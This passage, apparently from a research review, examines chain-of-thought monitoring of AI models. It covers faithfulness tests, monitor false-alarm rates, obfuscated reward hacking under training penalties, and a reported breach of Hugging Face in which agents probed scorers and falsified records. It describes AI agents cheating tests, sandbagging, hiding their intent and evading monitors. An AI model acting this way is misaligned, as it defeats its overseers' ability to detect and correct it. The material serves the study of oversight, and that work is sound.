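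The monitor's own ability matters too. When OpenAI had many monitors read the reasoning of GPT-5 Thinking, larger monitors and those that reasoned for longer generally did better. In a separate test on a smaller model, o4-mini, the monitor's performance improved faster with extra reasoning when it could see the chain of thought than when it could see only actions. This is encouraging for a plan that many safety researchers favour, in which a weaker model that people trust oversees a stronger one that they don't, because the weaker model could make up for some of its disadvantage by reasoning for longer.

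Larger models can do more of their reasoning silently, which makes them harder to monitor. To test how much this matters, OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding, and compared their monitorability at equal levels of capability. It found that a smaller model doing more reasoning could often get similar results to a larger model doing little, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawbacks of choosing the smaller model the monitorability tax. The developer pays for more computation, may lose a little capability, and may have to wait longer for each answer.

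OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium one was noticeably off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. It also measured capability on the same sorts of tasks it used in training. The result also doesn't show that companies will accept the tax when a competitor does not.

These measurements also describe models that are now about a year old. OpenAI's more pessimistic study from November 2026 relied mainly on two proxies rather than on monitors' scores. The proxies, which the study called imperfect, were how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. UK AISI reported in December that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests. The advantage of reading the reasoning is well supported for 2025 models, but its size in current models is less certain.

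### Is the test measuring anything?

An intervention test works only on questions where the hint changes the answer. The original study kept every question on which the hinted answer came up more often with the hint than without. But with only 30 runs of each version, chance alone produces such a difference on about half of the questions where the hint does nothing. Guan and colleagues found that these questions could distort the results, because the monitor is penalized for missing an influence that wasn't there.

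Researchers can address this by keeping only the questions with a large difference, say more than 1.96 times its standard error, a conventional cut-off for statistical significance. If they choose the questions and measure the effect with the same runs, they will tend to choose questions where luck exaggerated the effect. The code that OpenAI released in April 2026 therefore splits the 30 runs in each group at random, using 18 to choose the questions and the other 12 to calculate the score. With 18 runs, a hint has to raise an answer's frequency from 20% to roughly 50% for the question to qualify.

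This correction removed the original study's evidence that monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, late in a large reinforcement learning run. That decline could have meant that the model was learning to hide its sandbagging. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few to report a score. The model was often getting questions wrong for ordinary reasons, so there was little sandbagging to detect. But nobody has shown that the monitors would still have caught real sandbagging at that stage.

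In August 2026, outside researchers who had worked with the released tests argued that measuring monitorability remains an unsolved problem. They tested three small reasoning models and found that, on average, only 16% to 24% of the questions in two of their sets passed the filter, and 3% to 5% in a third. Different questions passed for different models, so any difference between two models' results may partly reflect the questions used.

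The researchers also rebuilt the "impossible" programming tasks and found that some were possible. To create these tasks, OpenAI takes a known solution and demands a much shorter or faster one. But people often write longer programs than necessary to keep them readable. One known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, yet the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced a correct program of 93 characters. The test counts this as cheating, so it marks a monitor down for correctly finding nothing wrong. When the limit was far too tight, at 20 characters, the model raised it to 2,000 and continued. Models sometimes justify such changes as correcting a typo, and whether that is cheating is a matter of judgement. On the tasks with length limits, the monitor's score varied by about 17 percentage points depending on what the researchers counted as cheating.

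The critics' broadest complaint is that only the outcome-property tests deal with harmful actions. A monitor that notices when a hint has influenced an answer may not notice sabotage. OpenAI acknowledges a related difficulty: better-aligned models misbehave less often in tests, so researchers have fewer cases to measure. The critics would prefer a shared collection of real incidents, although companies have commercial reasons not to contribute to one.

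### Ninety real alerts and 999 false ones

Misbehaviour is usually rare outside tests, so most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it scores well. Suppose a company runs its agents 100,000 times and 100 of those runs are bad. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad runs and gives false alarms on 1% of the others will flag 90 bad runs and 999 others.

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
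| Monitor raises an alert | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Monitor raises no alert | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 8% of the alerts are real, even though this monitor scored 0.891 above. It would get the same score if half of all runs were bad, because the score doesn't depend on how often misbehaviour occurs. That makes sense for comparing monitors across tests, but a company can't tell from the score how many false alarms its staff will face.

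If each alert takes half an hour to check, 1,089 alerts take about 545 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. Each check may take longer if the agent has worked for days. A reviewer who has just dismissed eleven false alarms may also check the twelfth alert less carefully. A rule that staff must pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes would also be hard to keep, because it would repeatedly interrupt harmless work. OpenAI applies its rule only when an alert is severe enough to page someone.

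The company could raise the threshold. If the monitor then caught 60% of the bad runs with a false alarm rate of 0.05%, it would produce 60 real alerts and about 50 false ones. Reviewers would have far less to do, but the monitor would miss 40 bad runs instead of 10. If the bad runs involve agents cutting corners in their code, 60 examples are plenty for developers to understand the behavior and try to fix it. But if a single run could do serious damage, 40 misses are far too many.

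Another option is to have a second monitor check every alert before a person sees it. If the second monitor kept 95% of the real alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones, reviewers would get about 86 real alerts and 50 false ones. This looks much better than raising the threshold, but the estimate assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. A second copy of the same model with a similar prompt would probably misread many of the same transcripts.

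The published figures on real monitors are hard to compare with the example. LLMBase reports that about 1,000 conversations between OpenAI staff and coding agents triggered alerts of moderate severity that needed human review. Calculating a false alarm rate would also require knowing how many conversations the monitor read and how many of the alerts were real. The monitor also flagged every conversation that employees had reported independently. That is reassuring, but employees report only what they notice, so matching their reports doesn't show that the monitor would catch something subtle or an agent trying to avoid it.

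### What the Hugging Face transcripts offered

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case of people reading agents' reasoning after something went badly wrong. OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The transcripts were most useful for narrowing down the agents' motives. METR concluded that most agents were more interested in learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, than in stealing the answers to their test. Someone who saw only their actions might reasonably have guessed that they wanted the answers. In a sample of 100 agents, an AI model labelled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for about 30. METR didn't have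 time to check the labels in detail, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

Reading the reasoning also helped METR tell whether the agents had misunderstood their instructions. In small samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often wrote that they or other agents were doing something the task wasn't meant to involve. It found no agents that decided the breach was part of the task. Clearer instructions would help prevent another incident if agents were confused, but might do little to stop agents that knew the breach wasn't intended and went ahead.

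In the cases METR saw where agents tried to falsify their records, they wrote that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, never that they wanted to deceive people. They also showed little interest in disguising their chain of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why, but one of its guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the agents had learned not to worry about who might read it. If so, the transcripts were informative partly because the agents weren't thinking about anyone reading their reasoning.

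OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning that models had written during training. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident, and that in one run agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The evidence was readable before the breach, but OpenAI found the pattern only afterward.

Most of the transcripts METR received were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity in total. METR also found falsified passages in the transcripts, while OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be true only if those logs differ from METR's transcripts or if OpenAI missed some of the tampering. Some of the genuine text was also unclear, and METR marks passages in its quotations where it was unsure what the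 agent meant.

METR also depended on what OpenAI gave it. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. After METR questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and METR substantially expanded and revised its report. Few outside testers get this much access. In the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say that they now have days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and that access depends on staying on good terms with the model's developer.

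Nobody could read that many transcripts in the time available, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were difficult to check. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule that out.

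OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because hundreds of agents were writing openly about what they were doing, and a monitor needed to catch only one of them in time. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, and a known case is easier to catch than a new one. A fairer test would also count how often the monitoring pages staff about harmless research.

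An alert also has to lead to action. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a conventional security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to the same cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders didn't yet see the significance of the agents' communication. The agents' reasoning might have made that significance clear, which is a good argument for reading it alongside ordinary security logs. But OpenAI had let the test continue in June, so it is less certain that one more alert would have led it to stop the test in July.

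At the time, OpenAI monitored written reasoning mainly in its internal coding agents and gave less attention to research tests like this one. A later outside review found gaps in the monitoring's coverage.

### When the reasoning looks innocent

METR's analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, a mistake that matters for all monitoring of this kind. In one case, an agent had described a harmful step as harmless, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to recheck this, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the step.

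*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) points to the same weakness, reporting findings that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. This complicates the result that monitors do better when they can see the reasoning. Seeing it helps when the agent writes down what it is really trying to do, but a plausible excuse can persuade the monitor to dismiss an action that would otherwise have looked suspicious. Something similar happened to the jury of AI judges that accepted a false claim about null characters.

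One response is to have one monitor read only the actions and another read everything, and to raise an alert if either flags a problem. Excuses in the chain of thought can't influence the actions-only monitor, although an agent can also put a misleading description in its actions. Monitors that read a model's activations could provide another independent check. But every additional monitor adds false alarms. If two monitors each had a false alarm rate of 1% and their false alarms never overlapped, the company in the example above would get 1,998 false alerts instead of 999.

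## Whether the written reasoning states the real causes of an answer

A monitor that accepts an agent's excuse usually can't check whether the stated reason is the real one. If a model writes that it chose answer B because of some fact, its reasoning is called faithful only if that fact helped produce the answer and the text leaves out nothing else that mattered. Reading the text more closely can't settle this, because an invented reason can look as sensible as a real one. Researchers therefore change a possible cause and see whether the answer changes.

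One way to test whether written reasoning states the real causes of an answer is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, as in OpenAI's intervention tests. Researchers also cut or alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and look inside models for signs that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

### Planting a hint

Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-14B, an openly available reasoning model, on 398 multiple-choice questions. They asked each question plainly, then again with a hint stating that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. In one case, the model first answered correctly that Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem concerned pilgrimages. It switched to the option about rebuilding trade routes when the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured that option.

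With the hint, the model gave the expert's wrong answer to 112 of the 398 questions. The researchers picked out the 48 of these that it had answered correctly without the hint, because the hint probably caused those errors. In a small set of selected cases, 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert. If that rate held for all 48, about 35 would mention the expert and 13 would not. The other 350 questions can't show whether the reasoning states the real cause of an answer, because there is no good evidence that the hint changed the answer.

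Mentioning the professor doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, because a model could still misdescribe how the professor's opinion affected its choice. Li and colleagues don't treat the 73% as evidence that the model described that effect correctly.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, before reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two cues they planted. They either reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A), or put a suggested answer in the prompt. Both cues influenced the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as evidence against the simplest causal picture, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

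Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, hidden data that listed the answer, and code that appeared to come from the grader. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

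Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Reinforcement learning taught the models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is the most worrying of the early results because it comes closest to real misconduct. A monitor that looked for open admissions would have missed nearly all of the cheating.

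### Newer models, and how much depends on the judge

Young repeated the hint test on 12 openly available models, asking each one 498 questions without a hint and with each of six hints. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. The acknowledgment rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to the user's opinion (53.9%).

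A keyword search found a larger contrast, with models acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only about 28.6% of their final answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, another 2026 study, reports a similar result from inserting text directly into models' reasoning. The text reliably changed the outputs, but models almost never referred to it when it was blatantly misaligned. Someone who can read only a model's answers and explanations therefore misses much of what its reasoning would reveal.

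Disclosure scores depend heavily on who does the scoring, so they don't establish that disclosure rose from 25% to 90% in a year. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For hints based on the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Differences of a few points between studies therefore mean little, but the range across Young's 12 models is too wide for scoring differences alone to explain.

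Newer models are not always more open about what influenced their answers. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested 11 models from six families. They measured how often each model followed a simple hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but 38 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is less certain because outsiders see only a summary of that model's reasoning.

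An unmentioned hint may also have influenced the answer through the text. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option A, and the argument then leads it to choose A. The text helped cause the answer even though it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found evidence that unmentioned hints can do this. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought flagged by the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when given a larger reasoning budget. A low disclosure rate shows that readers can't rely on the text to disclose an influence, which is a problem for oversight, but it doesn't show that the text played no part in the answer.

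### Changing the reasoning itself

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They had a 175-billion-weight Anthropic model write short explanations, typically three to six sentences long, then altered the explanations in four ways.

Researchers cut a model's reasoning short and had it answer from what was left. In another test, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. One problem said that 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four, and the model had multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6% and chose a wrong option. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model only needed extra computing time, and paraphrased it to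 test whether the model had hidden information in its choice of words.

Dots brought no gain in accuracy, and paraphrased text worked about as well as the original, so neither result supported the more exotic explanations. GPT-6 Astra's gain from added numbers suggests that the result for dots no longer holds for every model. The effect of cutting the reasoning short varied widely by task. Having the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Larger models also relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, probably because they could do more of those tasks without it.

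If altering a written step changes the answer, the model can use that step, but it may not have relied on it in the original run, because it may have just reread the altered transcript and followed it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried to distinguish relying on a step from following altered text. They gave small models chains of two to six lookups among made-up words and had them write down each result. In one test, they replaced a written result with a different word. In the other, they left the text alone and changed only the activations at that point, copying them from a run in which the step had a different result. If the final answer changed to the one implied by the altered step, the model was using the step.

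For Qwen3-4B, editing the text changed the answer as predicted 88.2% of the time, and replacing the activations with copied ones did so 76.9% of the time. Changes at random positions did so only about 11% of the time. The answer therefore depended mostly on the written steps, but editing the text gave a higher estimate of their importance than replacing activations did. The gap was largest, at about 20 percentage points, on the easiest problems. Part of it may arise because replacing activations is a weaker intervention, which worked only 83% of the time even when applied to the underlying fact in the prompt.

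The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as problems got longer. Its activation score fell from 68% for two lookups to 30% for six. However, the researchers kept only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which were 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) explains that this common filter can distort results because it changes the mix of runs that reach the answer through the written steps and runs that use a shortcut around them, as well as the mix of easy and hard problems. This makes the comparison between the two Qwen models less reliable.

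### When the model settles on an answer

A model may choose its answer first and then write a justification. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested for this in five small models that were not trained as reasoning models. The researchers built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and used them to predict the model's eventual answer to two-option questions just before it wrote its first word of reasoning. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

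Most scores were above 0.9 for questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sport, so the answer was largely predictable before the reasoning began. Scores for logical deduction, where writing out the steps generally helped the most, were only 0.69 to 0.88. One would expect this if the models were working out more of the answer as they wrote.

The researchers then pushed the activations toward the opposite answer while the model was writing. The model often switched its answer and sometimes invented a fact to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the push rarely changed the answer in the one reasoning model they tried.

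Results from a reasoning model on harder problems look better for monitoring. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked how OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b arrived at its answers to competition maths problems. Almost all chains of thought began with no identifiable guess. At some point the model settled on an answer, and the steps it wrote after that seemed to have no influence on the result. The early part of the text is therefore informative on hard maths problems, but on easy questions the whole text may have no influence on the answer.

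### Hints that take work to use

The main objection to the hint experiments is that their hints were too easy. A model can use the hint "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" without writing anything, so it doesn't need to mention the professor. The argument about serial depth implies that a hint that takes many steps to work out should leave traces in the text.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this by giving models clues to maths problems that each had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers that a model could hardly guess, so a model that got one right had presumably used the clue. The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a software log that gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They also measured how well a model could solve each clue when it had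 to answer immediately.

METR found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, it almost always showed the steps of solving the clue or said that it was using one. There were only three plausible exceptions in 21,272 such runs. METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge from the problem and the reasoning alone whether there had been a clue. This detector caught about 99% of clue use, even for clues so easy that the models often didn't mention them, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the honest solutions.

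Models usually ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them rely on the clues. This prompt may also have made the models more open about using them. The results held up under modest attempts to make the models hide what they were doing.

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using Google's Gemini models. They distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer the model could have given without it from reasoning that computes the answer. According to Dhoot and Hao, the Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely followed a complex one, and reasoned about it openly when they did.

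Dhoot and Hao repeated this on their 11 models with more complex hints. For example, a hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where X = 23 and D = 3. The sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. Even the worst model's rate of following complex hints without mentioning them was only about 5 percentage points above its baseline. Dhoot and Hao point out that this result doesn't show whether a model was unable to work out the hint without writing out the steps or was just less inclined to follow it.

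Further tests show that a task can require writing for one model and not for another. Most of the models needed to write out the multiplication of two long numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Models often write out even what they could do without writing, though they do this out of habit and could leave it out. In these tests, no model failed to mention the hint in more than 30% of the cases where it followed one, including cases where it didn't need to write anything.

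How reassuring this is depends on which kind of hint real misconduct resembles. METR, like Korbak and colleagues, expects planning covert sabotage to be complex enough that models benefit from writing out their reasoning. But a programming agent can cheat with little thought by writing the expected output directly into its code. The models that Chen and colleagues trained to exploit hints almost never mentioned doing so.

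### An unfaithful text can reveal, and a faithful one can mislead

Reasoning can be monitorable without fully stating what caused the answer. METR illustrates this with an invented chain of thought from a model that was given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, which makes 16, and later wonders what 16 plus 7 is. It then gives 23 as its answer to an unrelated maths problem. The dream story is false, so the reasoning isn't faithful in the strict sense, but a monitor can easily see that the model didn't get 23 by solving the problem.

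Reasoning can also be faithful but wrong, and a monitor may still approve it. The jury of AI judges approved an analysis in which the model mistakenly claimed that null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. If that claim really led to the model's verdict, the reasoning was faithful. Li and colleagues present the case only as an error by the monitor, since they can't show that this particular text was faithful.

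There is some evidence that the model's security reasoning affected its verdicts. Suppressing a pattern in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. But the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses from three models as incorrect, and stricter instructions made it reject almost everything. Two human experts agreed moderately well on the same material, so the task was difficult but possible.

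In their expert-hint experiment, a monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced set as changed by the hint or not. But the changed cases all gave the expert's wrong answer and the others gave the right one, so a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well. The perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful, or even whether the monitor needed it. The researchers then tried seven ways to find a small part of the network that carried the expert's influence, and none worked.

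Li and colleagues want researchers to state which property they are claiming, what material they examined, and which links between the model's computation, its text, its output and the monitor's verdict they have tested. The expert-hint study justifies using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Better monitors would improve the flagging without making it any safer to show students the text. The proposal would also prevent the expensive mistake of retraining a model to explain itself at greater length when the monitor is the weak point.

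### Are the tokens thoughts at all?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to reading a model's written reasoning as thought at all. They argue that training rewards correct answers but does not ensure that the tokens before the answer form a valid argument. When DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", the only certain change is one more token in its input, even though a reader imagines a sudden insight. The text may sound like human reasoning merely because the model learned from people who write that way.

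Some of the evidence comes from small models whose text a program can check. In one study, researchers trained models to find paths through mazes after writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm. Some models were trained on search steps from different mazes, and they did at least as well as those trained on the correct steps. In a separate study, people who saw a model's reasoning became more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

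A later study by some of the same researchers found more mixed results. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school maths problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answers zero would get about 15% right.

| Text the model learned to write before answering | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
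|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Steps from a different problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No steps | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models that wrote steps from other problems still answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly, but the model that wrote no steps did slightly better. The irrelevant text therefore didn't help, and the 82% is not strong evidence that the content of the steps doesn't matter. On longer problems, meaningful steps helped enormously. This fits the hint experiments, where the text mattered most when the model needed it.

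The partly scrambled text supports the objection better. None of it passed the program's validity check, but it helped the model a great deal. Even the model trained only on valid steps became less reliable on unfamiliar problems. The share of its correct answers that came with invalid steps rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid texts at 23 operations contained no error in form or arithmetic, so a reader had to compare them with the problem to notice that a step used the wrong quantity. Nothing in the training had encouraged the model to hide anything.

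These models had 124 million weights, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to leading systems. They also don't dispute that monitoring can remain useful. To be useful to a monitor, the text has to differ between good and bad behaviour in a way the monitor can detect, but it doesn't have to be a valid proof or resemble human thought. Researchers can test for that difference without deciding whether the tokens are thoughts, and METR's detector passed such a test. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt an agent's tool calls from their objection because those calls have effects outside the model.

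The objection does more to weaken the inference from sensible reasoning to good aims. If a model can write plausible steps that don't lead to its answer, innocent-looking text on an unfamiliar task is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the solution instead. That works for a maths problem with a known way to check the answer, but it helps less with working out why an agent did something or what it will do next.

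They also recommend that developers train these tokens for accuracy alone, even if the result no longer looks like language. Like Korbak and colleagues, they think heavier reinforcement learning may make the text less readable, but they don't think developers should try to prevent this.

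## How training changes what models write and what they can leave out

Keeping the reasoning readable is harder than training for accuracy alone, because training changes the text even when nobody scores it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt gets a score. The training program then compares each score with the group's average:

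*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_G)/*G*

Here *R*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, and *G* is the number of attempts. Training makes every token in attempt *i*, including the reasoning, more probable when *A*ᵢ is positive and less probable when it is negative.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task with weak tests. Six attempts are honest and fail. Two cheat and pass, but only one mentions the cheating in its reasoning. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives both cheating attempts +0.75 and the honest ones −0.25. Training on these values makes cheating more common, but it doesn't favour omitting the cheating from the reasoning over mentioning it.

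### Rewards for results alone

Rewarding a model only for results does not encourage it to hide anything, and early in training its reasoning can even become easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tested this across several model families, using rewards that a program can check. The improvement depended heavily on the training data, especially on how varied it was and whether it included practice in following instructions. Training on very hard problems brought almost no improvement. Letting models write longer responses during training could also reduce the improvement, even when it raised their scores.

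The paper suggests that the improvement comes from models settling into narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. Its analysis of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, shows that the more monitorable models drew more on the prompt when answering, but often less on the reasoning. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the reasoning mattered more to the answer.

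Results-only training looks worse when the reward is flawed, as rewards for complicated tasks often are. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three openly available models on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward. In the second, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, one from Gemini and one from Claude, and earned more for favouring Gemini. The third rewarded programs that passed some but not all of their tests.

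The models did what the rewards favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for control models trained on correct rewards. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. On the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit but then wrote answers that were sometimes three times too long. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model mainly reasons about what its prompt asks for, while training teaches it to do whatever earns the reward.

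The monitor saw the task and the reasoning but not the answer. Anyone who could see the answer could count the words, but the bias towards Gemini would be much harder to spot because a single comparison doesn't reveal it. The reasoning was almost no help in detecting that bias, and the monitor scored at most 0.04 out of 1 on a version of the g-mean² measure.

Rewarding results alone doesn't keep the text readable either. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train openly available models, notes that GPT-5 sometimes writes gibberish in its reasoning. The review still describes today's mostly readable reasoning as a "happy accident" worth protecting.

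### Penalties on the reasoning

If a monitor can catch cheating by reading the reasoning, a developer might want to lower the score of every attempt it flags. In the programming example, a penalty of one point would reduce the open cheat's score to 0, the same as an honest failure, and the average would fall to 0.125. Training would make the open cheat less probable, but it would reinforce the silent cheat more than before, because the silent cheat's score would be 0.875 above the average. The monitor would flag fewer and fewer attempts while the cheating continued.

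Baker and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, found that OpenAI's reasoning models often used complex tricks to get high scores in realistic programming environments. The researchers described reading the models' reasoning as "far more accurate than action-only monitoring", in a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. They then built this monitoring into the training reward.

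A little of this training made the agents more capable and better aligned, but too much led to what the researchers call obfuscated reward hacking. The agents kept cheating at a significant rate, but their intention to cheat no longer showed in the text. A developer who sees fewer alerts can't easily tell whether the agents have become better aligned or have stopped revealing their intention to cheat. The researchers therefore suggest that developers may have to avoid strong pressure on the reasoning and give up whatever improvement it would bring. They call this a monitorability tax, a term OpenAI later also used for what developers give up by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer.

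Before the penalty, these agents discussed their cheating openly, unlike the models that Yan and Hewitt trained. This may be because the two kinds of cheating require different amounts of planning. Getting around the tests in a real codebase usually takes several steps, while writing too much or favouring Gemini takes no planning. This would fit the earlier experiments, in which models wrote more about hints that were harder to use.

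In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally run a version of the experiment. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

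Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Over the same period, solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from about 89 to 80. On this rough estimate, the model still admitted to most of its hacks but used far fewer incriminating words when it did. A keyword search would have made it look much better behaved than it was. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in wording.

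OpenAI has also graded reasoning by accident, and concluded that this probably didn't substantially affect monitorability. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The findings from the two accidents don't necessarily conflict, since Baker and colleagues also found that the amount of pressure matters.

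The type of pressure may also matter. According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, earlier experiments gave inconsistent results, and in some the reasoning stayed legible under pressure. Yan and Hewitt cite work by Kaufmann and others (2026) that found obfuscation when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output. A penalty for writing about cheating creates such a conflict if cheating still earns reward. A penalty for swearing in the reasoning probably doesn't, because the model can stop swearing without losing any reward.

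### Training the answer can change the reasoning

Many developers therefore score only the model's final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this doesn't fully protect the reasoning, even when the monitor used in training never sees it. The paper identifies two ways in which training on the output also affects the reasoning.

A model that learns to make its answers look safe may also learn to make its reasoning look safe. Korbak and colleagues had expected this kind of generalization.

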